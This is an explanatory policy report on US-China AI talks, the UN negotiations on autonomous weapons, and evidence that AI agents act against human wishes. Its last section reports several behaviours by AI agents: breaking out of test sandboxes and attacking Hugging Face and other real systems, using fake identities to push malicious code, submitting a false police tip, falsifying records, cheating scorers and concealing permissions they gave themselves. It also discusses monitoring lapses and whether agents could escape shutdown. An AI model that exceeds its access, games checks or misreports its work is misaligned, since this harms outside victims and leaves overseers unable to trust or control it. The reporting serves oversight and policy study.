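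VOA also notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention it, and the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked for further comment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The evidence for it is therefore one official's description of a private conversation. The understanding is believable because it extends the 2024 nuclear statement and fits what Xi says in public, but it is a weaker commitment than that statement, which both governments put in writing.

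### Has the dialogue met?

Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November 2026. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as forthcoming, and by early December neither government appears to have announced that they had taken place. Officials may have met privately, and the presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but there is no published agenda, list of delegates or result from the dialogue itself. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working.

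The two countries have moved faster on trade. They set up a Board of Trade through the same series of summits, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A working group on agriculture was due to follow. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that farm trade was an easier subject than AI and chip controls, and that early results there could build trust.

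As of early December, Trump and Xi expect to meet again later in the month at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so tariffs and chips are likely to take up much of the meeting. Any agreement on AI there would almost certainly be between the two countries alone, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

### A real start, or only words?

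Some observers thought the AI channel was the most important result of the Washington summit. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports analysts' view that the channel may matter more in the long term than the extended tariff truce. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the attention to working-level contacts and crisis management. He told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) that these could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders could.

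The US government rejected international control of AI throughout the autumn but still agreed to discuss AI's risks with China, its main rival. The two governments have also begun to describe the issue in more similar terms. Xi talks of human control and Bessent of human judgment in command, so officials on both sides can use similar language without contradicting their leaders. In September Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but in November he spoke of "joint guardrails" and of "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

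Before the September summit, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" in Asia Times, arguing that the United States would concede nothing on the access to technology that China cares about most. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together.

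The sceptics are right about the texts themselves. The two governments have promised to exchange views and to establish a channel. Either could keep both promises while its companies released models that nobody had tested for misuse or for resistance to human control. Within days of the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

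Rivalry also affects how each side would use a channel. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", but an American company's agent carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July. If American officials assume that dangerous models are Chinese, they may use the channel to deliver complaints, as their predecessors did in Geneva. Chinese officials objected to export controls at those talks and now have newer restrictions to object to, because Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced computing just before the Shenzhen meeting.

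Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. That approach would leave room for incident alerts and comparing some safety tests, which require little sacrifice from the leading country. It would leave much less room for limits on what either side may build, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

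## What do the talks on autonomous weapons settle about control of machines?

Governments began meeting in Geneva in 2014, long before the first AI summit, to decide what to do about autonomous weapons, which act without further orders. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Governments have agreed that people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but not that the weapon itself must be predictable. In November 2026 they again put off deciding whether any new rules will be binding.

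### Why the talks regulate people

The talks are about machines that choose their own targets, but the drafts mostly set rules for governments, commanders and operators. This is partly because the talks build on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions when they attack. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in ThePrint that supporters of new rules see a gap in this law because it places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

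According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that the text had to keep the concept of human control because it is necessary for determining who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime.

Placing duties on people also suits the countries developing these weapons. In September 2026 Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw "big advantages" in the weapons and no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia took much the same position on civilian AI in the Security Council later that month.

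### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An expert group has led the talks since 2017. Its final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, contains a set of "elements" for a possible future instrument. The elements are not law. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said the delegations were not developing new international law.

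The elements cover weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States argued for years over this description. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to cover only systems with all three abilities, so that it would exclude guided missiles. Others feared that "identify" would make the description too narrow. The chair's draft had restored "identify" by January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

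Before the report was adopted, In den Bosch put two points of interpretation on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first was that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A government therefore could not exempt a weapon by saying it had designed the weapon for something else.

The second concerned targets. A weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning the attack choose a particular enemy formation themselves. It still fits the description if they specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which objects to attack.

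### The wording on human control

A November 2024 version of the draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase means that the amount of control required depends on the circumstances. A gun defending a ship against incoming missiles on the open sea might need little supervision during an attack, whereas a drone searching for vehicles in a town would need far more.

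Most states liked this flexibility, but they disagreed about whether the law requires human control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, argued that existing law implies a duty of human control. The United States regarded control and judgement as useful guidance on obeying the law, not as legal requirements in themselves.

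The draft of July 2026 still had a paragraph requiring human judgement and control, with four specific measures for putting this into practice. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep this level of detail. The ICRC has also proposed measures of this kind. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, it wants limits on which targets a weapon may attack and on where and for how long the weapon may operate, along with an effective way to deactivate it. A commander can set most of these before launch, without having to watch the whole flight.

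The text became weaker in the last week of talks. The United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. The main phrase had also changed by the final day, when the chair and Türkiye were referring to "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes the judgement but not necessarily the control. It is unclear whether anyone intended that difference, but a government that wanted automated controls could use it.

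Türkiye also stated that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. It read another clause as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters a person had authorised beforehand. Other governments need not accept this reading, but it shows how little a state could think it had promised.

### The missing requirement of predictability

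The July draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and the weapon's operation to be traceable and explainable. These requirements came closest to treating human control as a property of the system as well as a duty on people.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists these terms among the deletions from the adopted text, along with references to design, development and ethics. In den Bosch summarises what remains as a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

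The objections were only partly political. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations thought certain terms in the draft were not agreed concepts in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation said that the words had separate technical meanings, and that what mattered was enough predictability and explainability to inform human judgement. But governments could have defined the unclear terms. The chair tried to clarify the disputed language on 3 September, the day before the group adopted the report without the words.

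The group also dropped a paragraph on producing the weapons. Under the earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states would "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

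The March 2026 draft kept the principle of accountability. It repeated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control", as Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) notes. The coalition, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the principle. Investigators would still have to decide whether the operator, the commander or the officials who bought the weapon were at fault.

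### One strike, three explanations

A loitering weapon circles over an area until it finds something that matches its target profile, and then attacks. Suppose an officer learns that the enemy is moving soldiers in a certain model of bus, and sends a weapon to spend three hours searching a road for that model. In the second hour, the soldiers get out and the bus returns to civilian service. The weapon destroys it and kills the civilians on board.

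The weapon is autonomous under the group's description because the officer chose a class of target and the weapon selected the bus. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. The officer's failure to foresee the strike does not by itself make it unlawful, and the legal assessment depends on why the strike went wrong.

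**Unlawful use.** The officer may have known that ordinary passengers used the same model of bus, or that the information about the soldiers would soon be out of date. The fault then lay in the decision to launch, and the draft covers this case best. The July version prohibited using an autonomous weapon when its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. The adopted elements still include prohibitions based on that law.

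The ICRC wanted a stricter rule that would have prevented this attack by limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus is a lawful target only while the enemy is using it for military purposes, and this can change during the flight. Earlier versions of the draft contained this restriction, but the July version did not.

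**Technical failure.** Suppose instead that the officer ordered an attack on tanks and a damaged sensor mistook the bus for one. The draft addresses this indirectly, through legal reviews of weapons and measures to reduce risk during their development and use. Officials who failed to test the weapon properly could be blamed. But if everyone had taken reasonable care, there might be nobody to punish. Whether the state owed compensation would be a separate question, since an accident in war is not always a breach of the law.

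**Unpredictable behaviour.** In the third version, nothing is broken. The weapon's recognition software has learned from its training images to classify long vehicles with a load on the roof as missile launchers, and the bus has luggage on its roof. The mistake is similar to that of the video-game agent that learned to run to the coin's usual location. No test included a bus like this one, so nobody knew about the problem.

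The draft covers this case only in part. An officer who knew, or should have known, that the software was erratic could not lawfully rely on it in a place full of civilians. But if the officer had good reason to trust the weapon, a rule about anticipated effects is of little use, because nobody anticipated this effect. The deleted requirement of predictability would have made the government more responsible for finding such faults before it deployed the weapon, though no requirement could guarantee that testers found all of them.

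The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier can surrender within seconds, and a machine may fail to recognise the gesture. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using these weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The July draft did not include this ban.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group left the next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 that would prohibit some kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict others. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.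 The opponents argued that existing law was enough.

The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the states that objected. Russia held up the agenda on the first day because it wanted the EU and other observers to speak only in one session at the end of the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that both countries worked to weaken the proposal in the closed talks that followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, and the account draws partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But its description of the final compromise matches other reports.

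By Thursday evening, delegates had marked every operative part of the proposal as disputed by putting it in brackets. On Friday, some suggested a "framework protocol", but few seemed to know what that would be. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

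The final mandate gives the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will write the text and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, said governments would decide the legal form only after drafting the text. The United States and Russia can therefore help write the rules without committing to obey them, and either could still block a protocol at the end.

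Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that she admitted it could look like a glass half full or half empty. The favourable view has some basis, because the previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and governments have now agreed to write the instrument itself. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

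The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity to agree a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. It pointed to a resolution that the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved in October. The 163 states that supported the resolution called for the negotiation of an instrument. They outnumber the members of the weapons convention because every UN member can vote in the committee.

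The resolution shows how isolated the opponents are, but it can't force them to negotiate. Its supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could contain stricter rules, but the countries whose weapons matter most probably wouldn't join it.

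China's position is less clear. It publicly supports a binding instrument, but according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, it will probably be cautious about anything that would limit its military advantages. In September, China told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

### The summits on responsible military AI

Besides choosing targets, armies use AI for tasks such as intelligence, planning and logistics. In 2023 the Netherlands started a separate series of summits where governments discuss these wider uses with companies and researchers. The third, in A Coruña in Spain, ended in February 2026 with a non-binding declaration. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed, and the United States and China did not, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). Capacity's *US and China snub military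 AI agreement at global summit* names Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* argues that middle powers should continue the summits whether or not the United States and China take part, because they can still help each other develop rules and expertise. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

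The United States has also changed its position at the UN. It supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation saw the 2025 resolution as a step towards global governance. Russia attended a June 2026 meeting of governments to discuss what to do next, but the United States did not.

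### How far this carries over to other AI

Parts of the draft would work well outside war. A definition based on capability suits general-purpose AI, which has no single intended use. The limits on a weapon's targets, area and time also have civilian equivalents. A company could restrict which computers an AI agent may enter, end its access after an hour and keep a reliable way to stop it. These measures would apply whether an error came from careless instructions or from the system's own behaviour.

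The rules on responsibility are harder to transfer to civilian AI agents. An army has a chain of command, and somebody in it decided to launch the weapon. The developer of an AI agent, the company that adapted it and the customer who uses it have no common superior. The law of war does not help either, because it applies only in armed conflict.

Using a weapon also has a different purpose from using an AI agent. An officer who launches a weapon intends to destroy something and must justify the choice in advance, whereas a person who asks an agent to tidy a database has no reason to consider whether it might attack a hospital's network. The weapons draft also rests on the assumption that the main danger is a system that chooses the wrong target while carrying out its mission. Nothing in the chair's summary of the adopted elements deals specifically with a system that deceives its operators,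 copies itself or resists deactivation.

The talks are therefore good evidence that governments accept human responsibility for machines, but much weaker evidence that they would accept rules on how machines must behave. Weapons should have been an easier case for such rules, since armies already test what they buy and want it to work as expected. But the group could not keep a predictability requirement even in a non-binding text. A similar requirement for civilian models would face the same objections about undefined terms, and companies would resist it too.

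Some military AI is also outside these talks. A general-purpose model that recommends targets to an officer would not normally count as an autonomous weapon, because the officer chooses the target. The understanding between the United States and China that Bessent described might apply to such a model during a major operation.

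## What evidence is there that AI systems act against human wishes?

Until 2026, warnings about AI systems acting on their own rested mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. That year AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations, although nobody had told them to, and their developers published long accounts of what had happened. Governments therefore have documented cases of both misuse and harmful behaviour by AI systems. A misuse case usually comes with a victim, a suspect and a law that the suspect broke, whereas governments usually learn of harmful behaviour by an AI system weeks later, from a company's report on its own product.

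The strength of the evidence differs across three claims that people often treat as one. The evidence leaves little doubt that AI systems sometimes disobey. It also shows that they can disobey in pursuit of an aim, usually to finish a task that people set them. There is much less evidence that a system could escape correction.

### How much misuse has anyone measured?

Criminals and governments already use AI in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later the company described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few decisions.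 Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic published little that outsiders could use to check its account.

Tests give some idea of how much AI could help attackers. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), a news article, describes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In May 2026 a version of Claude Mythos completed an attack on one simulated network in six of ten attempts. It completed another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. By the institute's measure, models' ability at cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. These are tests of capability and do not show how often anyone uses a model this way.

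The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. The best-designed study is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. All could use the internet, but only some could also use AI models. About 5% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial measured real laboratory work, which most studies do not, but it used models that are now more than a year old.

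Anthropic ran a more recent exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, using bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In passages of the company's report quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings are estimates, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

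There is even less evidence about chemical weapons. Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage, aided chemical weapons research* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 gave limited help, in tests, towards developing them. The model's safeguards failed, but this does not show how much closer the help would have brought anyone to a working weapon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

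In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to see the models' full ability. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no route to the internet or to other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of them were impossible.

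Agents that were stuck on these tasks got round the controls, reached the internet and set up an improvised message board. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

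The agents were looking for clues about how the test was scored. They could already get the answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI reported that, between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

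Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the attack the next day.

OpenAI could have found out much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, one team saw an agent use an earlier message board. On 27 June, after another alert, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

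Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised, in the reasoning they wrote before acting, that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Others refused, and a few took action to stop the transfer of private data. At least 7% of the agents whose records the researchers examined had falsified some entries. As far as the researchers could tell, these agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader.

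The researchers acknowledge that their investigation has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records. They and OpenAI agreed not to cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are two of the things a government would most want to know.

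### Claude on real systems

Anthropic's incidents started with a human mistake. An outside partner had built security exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access. In fact a misunderstanding between the company and its partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, each involving a different model:

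| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
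| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real |

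Nobody noticed these incidents while they were happening. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It published the first three cases a week later and found the fourth in August. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified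 continuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in late July, during tests in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake identities and pressed a software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused. Security monitoring flagged the activity, and the institute shut down the tests within about an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm.

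On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases, which are important because most had little to do with hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip written as if by a witness. The police found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

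Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the instructions in the police case told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The false tip may therefore not have been disobedience, though plainly nobody wanted it. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the Philadelphia police in October, a delay the police called unacceptable. Geo News also notes that OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal.

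The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an evaluation group where two of the Hugging Face investigators work, has documented dozens more such cases across all the major AI companies. These cases can't be reliably turned into a rate, because the companies that search hardest will find the most incidents, and a company that reports none may not have looked.

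### What the tests measure

Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in controlled tests, because they know how many chances it had. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published figures for reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 4.1%.

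The differences between models are the most useful part of this result. One of the strongest models had the lowest cheating rate, so cheating is not an unavoidable feature of capable AI, and what developers do in training evidently matters a great deal. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations an agent meets at work, and most cheating is harmless in itself. Faking a test result does not show that a model would break into a hospital. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that the habit carries over to tasks where more is at stake. This is plausible, since cheating on a test led to a real intrusion at Hugging Face, but the cheating rates alone cannot prove it.

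Even a low rate can produce many incidents. If ten thousand agents each had one chance to cheat, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 80 cases.

The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five cheated. More capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When researchers asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. Still, the result means an inspector could not rely on a model to report whether it had kept to the rules.

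Tests of this kind are becoming harder to trust because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model was certain, or that it behaved differently as a result. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model considers this possibility during ordinary work.

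Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, it judged that awareness of being in a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. The figure does not show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. If models behave better when they suspect a test, published misbehaviour rates are too low. But a model that believes its situation is not real might take risks it would otherwise avoid, which would make the rates too high.

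This uncertainty makes the apparent progress hard to judge. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better or are just more aware that they are being tested.

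### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February, before any of these incidents were public. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They found early signs in experiments of behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. They also warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected, because models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests.

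Bengio and colleagues gave governments a fairly confident judgement about the AI systems of early 2026, but no agreed estimate for later ones. They reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the damage could be severe.

The same report was firmer about misuse. It said that criminals and state-backed attackers were using AI in their operations, but that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out long attacks with many stages by themselves. The Hugging Face break-in, five months later, was such an attack, and no person directed it. It is also evidence about misuse, because a person who obtains an equally capable model without safeguards could order it to do the same.

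The UN's Scientific Panel also reported before most of the 2026 incidents became public.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can reasonably argue from the companies' own reports that the incidents are artefacts of the tests. Most of the serious incidents happened in exercises that asked the models to hack something, with the usual safeguards off and sometimes no legitimate way to succeed. In a follow-up test at OpenAI, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave as it did in the tests during ordinary use, when nobody has told it to carry out a cyberattack.

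People also made serious mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says a misconfiguration had already connected Claude to the internet, so Claude did not decide to break out. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, likewise classes the cases as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A further review by Anthropic, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox tools to reach outside systems it was not supposed to use.

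The human-error argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff were slow to react, but the company had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Human error is also a poor reason for reassurance, because companies will keep making mistakes as they run more agents, and governments need to know how a system behaves when someone has made one.

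The UK AI Security Institute tested the claim that models misbehave only because they think nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated versions of the institute's July incident, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore a weak excuse. The Philadelphia case also counts against the artefact argument, because companies sell agents to do work such as filling in web forms.

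### Disobedience with a purpose

The sceptics' strongest point is that none of these systems seems to have had a lasting aim of its own. Everything the agents at OpenAI did was directed towards passing a test, and Claude was trying to complete its exercise. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, once gave itself a permission it should not have had and then hid the evidence. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that such behaviour came from trying to do the user's task, not from a hidden goal, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

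There is some evidence of other motives, but it comes from simulations. Anthropic describes cases in which models acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. Researchers designed these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

In the Hugging Face case, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. Their aims had changed during the run under the influence of other agents. This is very different from a model carrying a plan from one job to the next, but it means that people can't always predict from the task they set what an agent will be pursuing two days later.

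An AI system might not need a lasting goal to do great damage. An agent that tries to get round every obstacle could also try to get round a human supervisor, simply because the supervisor is stopping it from finishing its task.

### Could they escape correction?

So far, agents have stopped when people cut off their access or shut them down. Hugging Face shut them out of its systems on 13 July, and the UK institute ended its tests within the hour. For a real loss of control, agents would have to keep running after their operators tried to stop them, probably by obtaining computers the operators could not reach, and then withstand a determined effort to find them.

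OpenAI's experience is less reassuring. On 5 July, before the break-in, the company took the compromised software service offline, and it later rebuilt the service with tighter controls. Within days, agents had found a new way out and set up another message board. OpenAI could have ended the tests altogether, but that option helped little because the people responsible did not yet understand what they were dealing with and saw no reason to use it.

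*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay published on Planned Obsolescence by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The evidence supports calling the attack a warning more than it supports predicting that there might not be another. Predicting a catastrophe from these incidents requires assuming that capabilities will keep growing, that training will not remove the tendency to disobey, and that monitoring will fall behind. The trend in capabilities is well documented, but researchers dispute whether newer models are truly more obedient, and monitoring could improve quickly now that companies know what to look for.

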